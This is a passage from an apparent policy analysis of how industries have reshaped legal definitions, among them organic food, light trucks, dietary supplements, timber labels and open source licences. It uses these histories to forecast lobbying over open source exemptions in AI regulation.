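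The rule makes it harder for a lenient certifier to miss a fraud, but farms still pay the certifiers, so the incentive to be lenient remains. It also came 18 years after the Harvey ruling. The companies that cheated used false paperwork instead of lobbying for a looser definition, because it was cheaper.

### Co-optation, or the price of growth

*Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards*, by the sociologists Daniel Jaffee and Philip Howard (2010), is the best-known academic account of these struggles. Jaffee and Howard compare the organic label with fair trade, which promises better terms to farmers in poor countries, and argue that both movements threatened the profits of large food companies. The companies, in their account, responded by joining the movements and helping to renegotiate the standards. Co-optation in this sense is broader than capture, because a company can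 co-opt a movement by buying its best-known brands and selling their products on a huge scale, even if no rule changes. General Mills bought Cascadian Farm, a pioneer of organic frozen food, before the federal rules took effect, and Dean Foods bought the organic dairy Horizon soon afterwards.

The 2005 amendment and the 2013 change fit their account well. The 1998 retreat fits it less well, as do the rules on enforcement and animal welfare, which came after they wrote. Corporate power alone would not explain why the industry's own association sued for stricter treatment of hens.

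Defenders of looser rules reply that such rules let organic farming grow. The National Organic Coalition's *What is the Organic Foods Production Act* puts organic sales at $6 billion before the federal programme and more than $60 billion now, with over 26,000 certified farms and businesses, against about 4,600 in 1994. Certified land grew more slowly, from about 1.8 million acres in 2000 to 4.9 million in 2021, when it still made up less than 1% of American farmland. Imports and higher prices explain part of the gap between sales growth and land growth. The coalition is an advocacy group that generally wants strict rules, so it has no reason to credit loose ones with the growth.

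The timing can't settle whether loose rules caused the growth. The ruling against synthetics never took effect, so there is no strict market to compare with, and the number of certified farms was already growing by about 12% a year in the early 1990s, before any federal rules. Individual cases are easier to judge. If the pretzel bakery had lost the "organic" label over a processing aid and switched to "made with organic flour", it could have cut its organic ingredients from 95% to 70%. For every 100 tonnes of ingredients, farmers could have lost an order for up to 25 tonnes of organic crops. The growth argument is therefore quite good for minor processing aids.

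The growth argument is much weaker for hydroponics and porches. A hydroponic greenhouse adds to organic sales without adding organically managed soil, and it competes with farmers who look after their soil. An egg company that keeps hens on a porch supports grain farmers by buying organic feed, but it undercuts egg producers who pay for pasture. Whether either case counts as growth in organic farming depends on what "organic" means, which is the question the argument was supposed to resolve.

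### The add-on labels

Farmers who think the federal standard has become too weak can't use the word "organic" for something stricter, because the law controls how the word is used. Their certifier also may not require practices beyond the federal rules as a condition of using its mark, unless it is enforcing a state's approved, stricter rules. Harvey challenged that restriction too and lost, because the judges thought Congress wanted uniformity. But they noted that certifiers could still make truthful claims about the products, and the department had already confirmed in 2000 that it would allow other environmental labels.

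A group of dissatisfied farmers used this opening to found the Real Organic Project after the hydroponics vote. It certifies only farms that already hold the federal certificate, and requires them to grow crops in soil and raise animals on pasture. At about the same time, the Rodale Institute, the clothing company Patagonia and the soap maker Dr. Bronner's launched Regenerative Organic Certified. It also starts from the federal certificate, adds standards for soil health, animal welfare and the treatment of workers, and has bronze, silver and gold levels.

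The add-on labels let farmers who grow in soil distinguish their products for shoppers who care, without winning a vote in Washington. But they lose much of the advantage of a single national word, because shoppers have to learn what the extra seal means and farmers have to go through another inspection. The labels may also reduce pressure on the federal definition if its most demanding supporters put their effort into the new seals. The groups that run those seals don't have to take public comment or reserve seats for particular interests, and some of the seals' founders sell products that carry them.

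### Which parts of the machinery held

The bans that the public won in 2000 have lasted. In 2019 a senior agriculture official suggested to Congress that it was time to discuss whether some gene-edited crops could qualify as organic. Organic groups objected, and the ban remained. The bans have lasted partly because the rules name the excluded methods, so allowing one would require a visible change to the text. "Access to the outdoors" and "foster soil fertility" gave no such protection, because officials could accept a porch as outdoor access and a tank of water in place of soil without changing the text.

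The board's power to keep new synthetics off the National List has also survived, because Congress wrote it into the Act. On matters where the board only advises, officials ignored it in 1997, for most of a decade on hydroponics, and again in 2018 on animal welfare. Its reserved seats prevented any one group from taking over, but they did not stop the department from changing how many votes a decision needed.

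Lawsuits have been a weaker defence. Harvey won only where the Act was explicit, and Congress then reversed most of those wins. Where the Act was vague, the judges accepted any reasonable reading by the department, as legal doctrine then required. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear law means. That could help someone who, like Harvey, sues because the rules are too loose, but it would equally help an egg company that wants to overturn the outdoor space requirements.

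The certifiers performed worst, failing for years to catch frauds worth tens of millions of dollars. The fix was more inspections, more paperwork and scrutiny of more companies. Whether it is enough will depend on how closely the department supervises certifiers, which still earn their income from the farms they inspect.

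## Other definitions that industry tried to reshape

Unlike the organic label, the legal category of "light truck" is worth money because vehicles in it face lighter legal requirements, as open source models do under the AI Act. Some of the five definitions below were weakened under pressure, while others were not. Each case covers the definition and the benefits it brought, who pressed to change it, what changed and what was lost as a result.

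### Light trucks

In 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress ordered separate fuel economy standards for new passenger cars and for all other new vehicles, known as light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote the criteria in 1977. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to revise them, describes the main ways to qualify as a light truck. A vehicle can be built chiefly to carry goods, for example on an open bed. Or it can be fit for driving off road, meaning it has four-wheel drive or weighs over 6,000 pounds fully loaded, and passes four of five ground clearance tests. As a result, the same sport utility vehicle (SUV) can count as a car if it has two-wheel drive and as a light truck if it has four-wheel drive.

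Trucks had to meet a much lower standard. According to the Mackinac Center, a think tank, cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon (mpg) by 1985, while the first combined standard for light trucks, in 1982, was 17.5 mpg. The truck standard had reached only 20.7 mpg by 1996 and stayed there until 2004. Congress also used the classification in the 1978 gas guzzler tax, which today can add as much as $7,700 to the price of an inefficient car but doesn't apply to light trucks.

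Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 crossovers a year that average 25 mpg, and the target is 28 mpg if they are cars and 25 mpg if they are trucks. For many years, the fine for missing a target was $5.50 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon. The company would owe 30 × $5.50 × 100,000, or $16.5 million a year, if the crossovers counted as cars, and nothing if they counted as trucks.

Ford and International Harvester, which both made off-road vehicles, endorsed the ground clearance tests in 1977. Carmakers later lobbied mainly over the level of the standards, and from 1996 to 2001 Congress used its annual spending bills to stop NHTSA from raising them. The companies had less reason to fight over the definition, because they could redesign a vehicle to fit it. Among the 2024 vehicles that passed exactly four of the five clearance tests, 98.9% failed the test for approach angle, which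 limits how steep an obstacle a vehicle can drive up to without hitting its nose. The threshold is 28 degrees, but NHTSA found angles as low as 14, because some vehicles have low noses to cut air resistance.

That figure is good evidence that the four-out-of-five rule admits vehicles not designed for rough ground, but weaker evidence of motive, since buyers may simply like tall cars. NHTSA also had a reason to blame the old rules, because it was arguing for looser standards in the same document.

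| Route to "light truck" | Rule when NHTSA wrote its proposal | Proposal of December 2025, from model year 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road ability | Pass any four of five clearance tests | Pass all of four tests, with axle clearance dropped |
| Three rows of seats | Enough, if the seats fold or come out to leave a flat floor | Abolished |
| Hauling | No separate test | New minimum score based on payload and towing capacity |
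| Open cargo bed | Enough | Unchanged |

The three-row route was sensible at first but became outdated. In 1977 it covered passenger vans built on the same chassis as cargo vans. NHTSA later extended it to folding seats, and by 2024 no cargo van of that kind was left in the light-duty fleet. By then, a vehicle could qualify as non-passenger because it had an extra row of passenger seats. S&P Global expected the proposal to reclassify minivans, and probably most three-row SUVs built like cars, as passenger cars.

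Light trucks grew from 19.3% of new vehicles in 1975 to almost 65% in 2024. Sedans and station wagons fell from more than 80% of production to less than 25% over the same period, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's report on vehicle trends (EPA, 2026).

NHTSA considered tightening the criteria in 2010 and 2012 but decided to wait. Its *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), the final rule signed on 25 September, amended the classification. *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule* (Cuccio, 2026) describes the change as closing a refuge that most carmakers had used.

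Officials corrected the definition only after it had lost most of its value to carmakers. Congress had cut the fines for missing the standards to zero in July 2025, so the carmaker in the example would now save nothing by calling its crossovers trucks. The final rule also lowered the standards. Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) reports an expected average of about 34.9 mpg by model year 2031, compared with the 50.4 mpg that the previous rules would have required.

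Average fuel economy rose to 22.0 mpg in 1987, fell to 19.3 in 2004 and did not pass its 1987 level until 2009, although each type of vehicle has improved greatly since 1975, according to EPA figures. Leaving out electric and plug-in models, sedans and wagons averaged 31.7 mpg in 2024 and truck SUVs 24.7, so an average truck SUV burns about 1,340 more gallons over 150,000 miles. The definition is not the only cause. Fuel was cheap for much of this period, and SUVs also earned carmakers much more profit than small sedans did, according to the Miami Herald.

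### Dietary supplements

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 defines a supplement as a product intended to supplement the diet that contains an ingredient such as a vitamin, mineral, herb or amino acid. Its list of ingredients ends with broader categories, including any "dietary substance" that people use to increase their total intake.

Unlike a drug maker, a company whose product meets the definition of a dietary supplement doesn't have to run clinical trials or wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the product. FDA's *Information for Consumers on Using Dietary Supplements* says that in many cases the company doesn't have to tell the agency about the product. The company can't claim that the product treats a disease, and it usually has to notify FDA in advance if an ingredient is new to the market. But if officials think a supplement on sale is dangerous,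 they have to prove it.

Manufacturers lobbied hard for the Act because they feared that the FDA was about to regulate vitamins more strictly. They urged customers to write to Congress, and a television advertisement showed armed agents raiding Mel Gibson's home over a bottle of vitamin C. One of the bill's two main sponsors, Orrin Hatch, represented Utah, where many of the companies are based. When President Clinton signed the Act, he praised manufacturers for working "in a conscientious alliance with consumers at the grassroots level". Many voters wanted the same thing as the industry, so capture is hard to separate from ordinary democratic success here.

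The National Academies' *Dietary Supplements* (2005) estimates that about 600 manufacturers sold 4,000 products when Congress passed the Act, and cites an FDA estimate of more than 29,000 a few years later. Recent estimates range from about 80,000 to 100,000. According to EBSCO, sales rose from $4 billion in 1994 to $53.6 billion in 2023, which is roughly six and a half times the 1994 level after inflation.

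The product counts are unreliable. The National Academies report also gives an average of 1,000 new products a year. At that rate, the market would have grown from 4,000 products to about 10,000 by 2000, not 29,000. The Act did not create a register that could settle the matter. The FDA has asked Congress to make listing mandatory, but an attempt to pass such a requirement failed in 2022. NutraIngredients' *US dietary supplement industry 2026 mid year regulatory recap* (2026) reported that Senator Dick Durbin's third listing bill was still in committee in July.

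The supplement industry is split over mandatory product listing. Nutrition Insight's *Supplement industry stakeholders debate mandatory product listing in the US* reports that the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade group, supports it as a way to build trust, while the Natural Products Association calls it paperwork that would not stop dishonest sellers. Health Law Advisor's *FDA's Office of Dietary Supplement Programs Signals Key Enforcement and Policy Priorities* reports that an FDA official has since said the agency's plans to modernise its oversight do not include a new push for listing.

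In 2026, manufacturers have pressed the FDA to broaden its narrow reading of "dietary substance" so that they can sell peptides (short chains of amino acids), probiotics and other ingredients that may never have been part of anyone's diet. The agency held a public meeting on 27 March to discuss the phrase. In its comments, the Natural Products Association (NPA, 2026) said that it had asked for the discussion and that Congress meant the category to be broad. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, presented slides at the meeting that quoted industry statements such as "DSHEA [the Act] was intended to be expansive". A law firm's alert, *FDA Considers Modernizing Dietary Supplements’ Regulatory Pathway* (2026), concluded that the FDA was willing to reconsider its reading. If the FDA adopts a broader one, the category will grow without a vote in Congress, much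 as the European Commission widened or narrowed its open source test through guidelines.

Geller and colleagues, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015, estimated that supplements send about 23,000 Americans to emergency departments each year. That is a small number for products that more than half of American adults take, but the burden of proof can keep a harmful product on sale for years. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant in weight-loss pills, in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004, by which time officials had reports linking it to about 155 deaths. Consumer Reports' *Dietary Supplements Safety Act* accepts that most vitamins are safe in normal amounts and objects mainly to untested products in the same legal category.

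### Two labels for timber

Both labels for sustainably managed forests come from private bodies. Environmental groups, foresters and timber buyers founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. It divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic members, so timber companies can't outvote the others. In 1994 the American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) and required its members to take part. The SFI later added independent audits and a product label, and it became a separate organisation in 2007.

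The timber industry wanted access to the green building market. The US Green Building Council runs LEED, a points system for rating buildings that many American cities, states and federal agencies require for their own buildings. Under the 2009 version, a project could earn one of 110 possible points if at least half of its permanently installed wood, by cost, carried the FSC label. SFI wood did not count toward that point, however well the forest was managed.

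One LEED point matters little to a builder but a lot to a timber company, because public contracts often require a LEED rating and architects choose materials the system favors. Timber companies and their allies asked the council to accept SFI wood on equal terms. Environmental groups replied that the SFI's rules were looser on matters such as clear-cutting and that companies had written the standard for themselves.

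The council drafted general criteria that any forestry label could try to meet. In December 2010 about 55% of those voting supported the change, but it needed two thirds, so the FSC kept its exclusive position. The industry's supporters then bypassed the council. Governors in Maine and Georgia ordered that new state buildings follow only green building standards that gave the forestry labels equal credit. The federal government's property agency also recommended Green Globes, a rating system that accepts SFI wood, as an alternative to LEED.

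In April 2016 the council added another way to earn the point, which let builders count SFI wood if they showed that all the timber in the building was at least legally sourced. The council presented this as a measure against illegal logging, a real problem that the old credit did nothing about, since builders could ignore the wood point altogether. The change also gave the timber industry most of what it had failed to win in the vote.

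The harm is hard to measure, because forests under the two labels differ in many other ways. FSC landowners lost an advantage that had helped pay for stricter management. But the sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that public comparisons between the two schemes had pushed the SFI to raise its own standard. A rival label backed by industry can weaken a strict one while becoming better than it would have been without that competition.

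### MongoDB's licence

The OSI's Open Source Definition for software dates from the late 1990s and sets ten conditions for licences, including a ban on excluding any field of use. OSI approval matters because Linux distributions and many companies' purchasing rules admit only software under approved licences.

MongoDB, an American company that makes a popular database, used an open-source licence until October 2018, when it switched to a licence it had written itself, the Server Side Public License. It objected that cloud companies could sell access to its free database and give nothing back. The new licence let anyone use, study and change the program, but anyone who offered it to others as a service had to publish the source code of everything used to run that service, including the software for monitoring, backup and hosting. Large cloud companies were unlikely to do that, so the clause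 worked much like a ban.

MongoDB submitted the licence to the OSI and revised it once after criticism. Reviewers on the OSI's public mailing list objected that the clause reached far beyond MongoDB's own code and singled out one kind of business. MongoDB withdrew its request in March 2019, saying that the community consensus it needed did not appear to exist, so the OSI never formally rejected the licence. When the search software company Elastic adopted the same licence in January 2021, the OSI's board stated that it was not an open source licence and that companies should not claim otherwise.

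The definition did not change, but the refusal hurt the companies. Two Linux distributions, Debian and Fedora, would not carry software under the licence, and Red Hat removed MongoDB from its commercial distribution. After Elastic's switch, Amazon and others continued the last open version of its program under a new name. Redis, another database company, met the same response in 2024. Elastic added an OSI-approved licence as an option later in 2024, and Redis did so in 2025. Both advertised their return to open source.

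MongoDB did not return to an open source licence, and its annual revenue grew from about $267 million in the year it changed its licence to about $2 billion six years later. A firm with a strong product could evidently succeed without the "open source" label, which made it easier for the OSI to keep its definition. MongoDB lost its place in some Linux distributions, but it took on no new legal duties, because no law attached an exemption to the term.

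The OSI's decision followed from the text of its definition, but it also happened to suit companies far larger than the one it disappointed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell hosted databases, and a licence they could not use threatened their business. Google and Microsoft were also among the OSI's largest sponsors.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that contain software, from baby monitors to operating systems. The European Commission's proposal of September 2022 exempted open source software unless someone supplied it "in the course of a commercial activity". According to the proposal's preamble, commercial activity could include charging for technical support or running a platform that earned money from other services. Recital 103 of the AI Act uses very similar tests for monetisation.

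A project covered by the draft would have had all the duties of a manufacturer, including assessing risks, writing technical documentation, handling vulnerabilities for years and declaring that the product met the rules. The adopted Act sets fines for manufacturers of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The Commission estimated total compliance costs for the market at about €29 billion, and expected the law to reduce companies' costs from security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year.

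Open source groups protested that the wording would cover charities. The Python Software Foundation gives away the Python programming language but also runs conferences and accepts sponsorship, so it could not tell whether it was a manufacturer. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe, the OSI and other groups wrote an open letter to EU lawmakers. They complained that nobody had properly consulted them and asked for the duties to fall on companies that profit from the software.

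Lawmakers rewrote the open source provisions before adopting the Act in October 2024. Three changes stand out:

- **A binding definition.** Article 3 defines free and open-source software. Its source code must be openly shared, under a licence that grants all the rights needed to access, use, modify and redistribute it freely. The AI Act has no such article.
- **A clearer line on money.** Charging for support does not count as commercial activity if it only recovers costs, and neither does accepting donations without aiming at a profit.
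- **A new category.** An "open-source software steward" is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for open source products intended for commercial use. The Eclipse Foundation is an obvious example.

A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents. It cannot be fined under the Act. A manufacturer that builds an open source component into its product must check the component's security and report any weakness it finds to the component's maintainers.

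Suppose the Eclipse Foundation maintains a networking library and a German company builds it into a smart lock. Under the first draft, both might have owed the full set of duties for the same code. Under the adopted text, the foundation owes only the short list of duties for stewards, and the company that sells the lock is responsible for its security.

The rewrite had drawbacks. Code that no manufacturer has adopted may have nobody responsible for fixing it, and a foundation whose members are large companies has lighter duties than a small firm that sells its own program. Those companies also benefited, because the foundations can keep maintaining the shared code they all rely on. But the lighter duties depend on something officials can check, which is whether the organisation sells the product or supports it. As adopted, the Act applies in full only from December 2027, so no steward has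 yet tested where that boundary lies.

### What a list like this can support

People remember the definitions of light trucks and dietary supplements because they see the results on the road and in pharmacies. Definitions that work for decades rarely make the news, so any list of well-known cases will overrepresent failures.

The distortion can be large. Suppose industries try to loosen 100 definitions and succeed with 20. If half of the loosened definitions become famous, but only one in twenty of those that hold, a list of famous cases will contain 10 that were loosened and 4 that held. A reader of that list would conclude that industry succeeds 71% of the time, when the real rate is 20%. These numbers are invented, and no official body keeps a census of contested definitions that could supply real ones.

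The problem also affects explanations, as the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had noticed that the governments of fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes examined a much wider set of developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared. Similarly, someone who studies only light trucks and supplements will notice vague words such as "primarily" and "dietary substance" and may conclude that vagueness ruins definitions. To test this, they would also need to look at vague definitions that survived.

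Including cases with different outcomes reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it. This section deliberately includes both failures and successes, so their ratio doesn't show how common either is. The cases can still show that something is possible, and a single counterexample can refute a claim that something always happens. Unless its enforcement goes badly, the Cyber Resilience Act refutes the claim that lobbying over an exemption always makes the definition worse. The SFI's rise shows that a supermajority vote is not enough to protect a standard.

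Whether a definition seems to have held also depends on when it is judged. In 2011, the FSC's place in LEED would have counted as a case where the definition held. Someone reviewing light trucks in 1987, when average fuel economy had just peaked, might have called the two-class system a success.

A bias in the opposite direction is harder to correct. Some definitions fail unnoticed and are never listed, because the first draft already contains the industry's wording or because officials extend a technical provision with little public attention. The folding third row provision was one of these, and NHTSA took decades to conclude that it no longer made sense.

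## What these histories predict for open source AI

Carmakers gained from the light truck rules and vitamin makers from the supplement law, but those gains alone don't prove capture. Scholars disagree about how much more evidence it takes to show capture, and the answer affects how much we can learn about AI from these histories.

### What counts as proof of capture

The economist George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now treat it as the source of the idea. According to Stigler, a government can help an industry by paying it subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products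 and fixing prices. Small groups win these favours because each member has a lot at stake, while the cost is spread across millions of voters who have little reason to study the matter. ProMarket (2021), which Stigler's old university publishes, traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson.

Stigler illustrated the theory with the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, so he expected low limits where the average rail journey was short. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks among the 48 states. In a later note he turned this into a general method for inferring a policy's real purpose from its effects.

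Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that method. Every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They ask for three things before anyone calls a rule captured:

- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

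Stigler's statistics don't show what the railroads did. States with short rail journeys may also have been crowded, and their legislators could have limited heavy trucks without any prompting from the railroads. His best evidence is a rule in Texas and Louisiana that it is hard to imagine anyone but the railroads wanting. It let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railway.

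Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board let in no new major airlines between 1938 and Stigler's article, and they think it is probably the closest American case. It still does not quite pass their test, because they find the airlines' part in it hard to prove.

These histories also describe two forms of capture that are possible with open source AI. In the form Stigler had in mind, firms use regulation to keep rivals out, for example by getting an exemption for open source AI narrowed until hardly any rival qualifies. In "corrosive" capture, firms weaken rules that cost them money, for example by getting the exemption widened until it fits a model with secret data and a restrictive licence.

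The public interest is hard to define, but Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers can infer it from statutes. This works fairly well for the AI Act, whose recitals give reasons for the open source exemption. The White House exemption for open-weight models has no statutory basis and no published reasons, so researchers have no stated purpose to compare a looser version against.

The July 2026 letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others clearly shows that the industry acted, but its intent is less clear. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to discourage government from banning or limiting open models, which he finds reasonable after what happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. Only the signatories know whether they thought of a voluntary test as a limit.

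### What researchers have found about AI companies

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Most of the experts worked at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Two were current or former congressional staff, four interviews were with Europeans, and nobody worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

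Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews. One example is presenting regulation as a handicap in a race with China. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, company influence over academic research in 10, and control of information about the models in 9. Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, while companies using rules against competitors came up in only three interviews. Most did not think companies had already captured American policy.

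One researcher at a European think tank mentioned industry attempts to weaken the AI Act by widening the open source exemption and raising the compute thresholds. Two experts independently cited Cédric O, the former French minister, who lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral. These accounts are evidence that companies tried to narrow the AI Act's scope, but they don't show that lawmakers adopted the exemption Mistral wanted.

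The counts show how many experts consider a channel important, not how often it changes a rule. The researchers found some of the experts through personal referrals and studied only American policy. They also warn against treating the study as a forecast, so it can suggest where to look for capture but not how likely a campaign is to succeed.

A larger successor, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The paper acknowledges that this cannot show whether the mechanisms affected any rule. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. People who follow a subject closely collect its scandals, and any list of famous definitions has the same selection problem. The mechanisms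 were also difficult to identify. Before discussing their answers, the two readers of each article had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and none of the same ones in 35.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American government consultations related to AI. Businesses cited less evidence than universities, government bodies and civil society groups did in comments of equal length. The paper found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm officials with technical information. Private meetings may work differently, and the White House briefed companies on its review framework in private.

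### When lobbying pays

The formula for the value of a lobbying campaign leaves out what the campaign costs. With that cost added, and false claims set aside for now, four numbers determine whether a firm should bother to lobby over a definition:

- *V* is the yearly value of the exemption to the firm.
- *C* is the yearly cost of meeting the strict definition.
- *L* is the yearly cost of lobbying.
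- *p* is the chance that lobbying makes the definition free to meet.

A successful campaign is worth the smaller of *V* and *C* to the firm, so lobbying pays when

*p* × min(*V*, *C*) > *L*

Suppose the exemption is worth €5 million a year to a firm, meeting the strict definition would cost €20 million, and lobbying costs €1 million with a 0.3 chance of success. The firm would not meet the strict definition, because doing so costs four times what it would gain. Lobbying has an expected value of 0.3 × €5 million, or €1.5 million, for an expected net gain of €500,000. If the exemption is worth only €500,000, the same campaign has an expected value of €150,000 and an expected net loss of €850,000. Lobbying breaks even when the exemption is worth about €3.3 million.

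These numbers are invented, but the value of the EU exemption is probably far below that point. If the exemption saves roughly €20,000 a year in paperwork per model, a firm would need about 170 models to justify a €1 million campaign. The formula therefore predicts that firms will spend little to influence the EU's definition of "open source" for the paperwork savings alone.

Firms can still find it worthwhile to lobby over a small exemption if they share the cost. Ten firms that each value the exemption at €500,000 have a combined expected gain of €1.5 million from a campaign that costs €1 million. Each is tempted to let the others pay, but the campaign remains worthwhile with only seven contributors. Signing an open letter takes a company little money or effort, so a long list of signatories doesn't show that the stakes are high.

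The payoff also depends on how long the definition lasts. If the €1 million is a single payment and the looser definition lasts, the firm with the €500,000 exemption can expect to recover its money in about seven years. The American light truck definition lasted for decades, so even a small yearly gain would have been worth pursuing.

### Four predictions and the evidence so far

The historical cases overrepresent famous failures, so they are better evidence of how definitions fail than of how often they fail. The predictions below cover the next few years.

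| Place | Prediction | Precedent | Sign that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | If a law gives open models relief worth millions, companies will get its definition loosened inside a large bill about other things | The 2005 organic amendment in a spending bill | A clause on open models in a spending or omnibus bill, with no hearing about it |
| Official interpretation | Officials will loosen the vaguest conditions without changing the law | Concrete porches that counted as outdoor access for hens | The AI Office accepts a "safety" clause that mainly hinders competitors |
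| Custodian | Companies that fail the OSI's definition will promote a rival one and leave the OSI's alone | The timber industry's SFI label | A law or purchasing rule that treats a weights-only definition as equal to the OSI's |
| Checking | While nobody checks models, false claims will be more common than campaigns to change the rule | Conventional grain sold as organic | The first official checks find many wrongly claimed exemptions |

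When a large bill reopened the AI Act in July 2026, lawmakers left the open source exemption for general-purpose models unchanged. That counts only slightly against the prediction about legal text, because the exemption saves developers too little to justify much effort. The 2023 dispute over the compute threshold fits the formula better, since keeping a model below the threshold spares developers far more expensive duties.

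The United States is a better test. If Congress writes the exemption from federal review into a statute, meeting the definition of an open model could immediately become valuable, because avoiding a delay of up to 30 days may be worth much more than avoiding European paperwork. The prediction would be wrong if Congress defined the term in a separate bill, after hearings, and then kept the definition strict for several years.

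The evidence is strongest for loosening by interpretation, though it is mixed. Between April and July 2025 the Commission loosened its conditions on safety terms and paid extras but tightened others. Nobody outside the process knows who asked for the looser clauses.

The interpretation in Washington could become broader or narrower. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, cites insiders who said that exempt open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities increased sharply. A public decision by the AI Office to reject a borderline licence would be good evidence against this prediction.

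Rival definitions already exist. The Linux Foundation and the G7 both define weaker grades with "open" in the name, but the G7's definition of "Open Source AI" is stricter than the OSI's. No known law yet treats a weights-only definition as equal to the OSI's.

The OSI has avoided some pressure because no legal exemption depends on its definition. If a government adopted that definition by reference, companies would have a reason to press the few directors who control it. A new version that no longer required complete training code would then deserve close attention, particularly if it had been discussed in private.

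Surveys of AI models have found many false claims to openness. The surveys are weaker evidence about legal exemptions, because the AI Office has not published a decision on any of them. Mistral has also become somewhat more careful with its wording, even without a ruling.

Lobbying over the definition should increase once the AI Office starts checking exemptions seriously, as long as the exemption is valuable enough. A firm that can claim the exemption falsely at an expected cost of €50,000 a year has little reason to lobby, because a successful campaign would save it only that much. With a 0.3 chance of success, the campaign is worth €15,000. If inspections and fines raise the expected cost of a false claim to €5 million, the same campaign is worth up to €1.5 million. An increase in lobbying would therefore be consistent with effective enforcement.

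### Where the analogy with food and cars is weak

Only a few dozen companies train models large enough for these exemptions to matter, whereas thousands of farms sell organic food. By Olson's reasoning, the AI industry should therefore be better organised and more dangerous as a lobby, but its companies want different things. Nvidia benefits when anyone can download a model, while Anthropic sells access to models it doesn't release for download. Favours are also easier to spot when there are few producers. If officials accepted a licence that excluded only companies with more than 700 million users, anyone could see that it was Meta's.

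AI also changes much faster than farming. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, a knowledge gap between officials and industry, and the concentration of resources as conditions that encourage capture, since officials get their expertise from the dominant companies. Fast change also shortens the life of a favourable definition. The Commission raised its lower compute threshold tenfold in three months, before the rules applied. A company that needs seven years to recover its lobbying costs can hardly count on the wording lasting that long. It would do better to build good relations with the officials who interpret the rules, which leaves less evidence than a change in wording.

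The largest difference from organic food is that the open source label gives AI companies a legal exemption rather than a price premium. Organic farmers lose money when others cheat, but an AI company keeps its savings when another firm falsely claims the exemption, unless the two compete directly. The AI industry therefore has less reason to police itself, so the organic record may be too optimistic a guide to open source AI.

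Stigler argued that industries seldom ask for cash because newcomers can claim the subsidy too, and the benefit soon goes to them. Similarly, if every competitor is exempt from the same paperwork, competition will force them to pass much of the saving on to customers. A company gains most from a definition that includes its own model and excludes its rivals'. Lobbyists may therefore ask for clauses tailored to a particular licence or way of earning money rather than a definition that covers everyone.

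### When strictness pays

Closed developers can gain from a strict definition because it leaves their open competitors with more duties. Suppose a closed developer expects to lose €10 million a year in sales if the definition widens. It spends €1 million on counter-lobbying, which cuts the open company's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.15 and its own expected loss by €1.5 million. The expected value of the open company's campaign is now €750,000, less than its €1 million cost, so the company may give up.

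There is little evidence that companies do this. In early 2024, one expert told Wei and colleagues that AI developers were not yet using regulation to build barriers because their products were not yet profitable. By July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and had to prove that they could make money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also expects pressure on a regulator from other groups, including media companies, lawyers and teachers whose work AI threatens.

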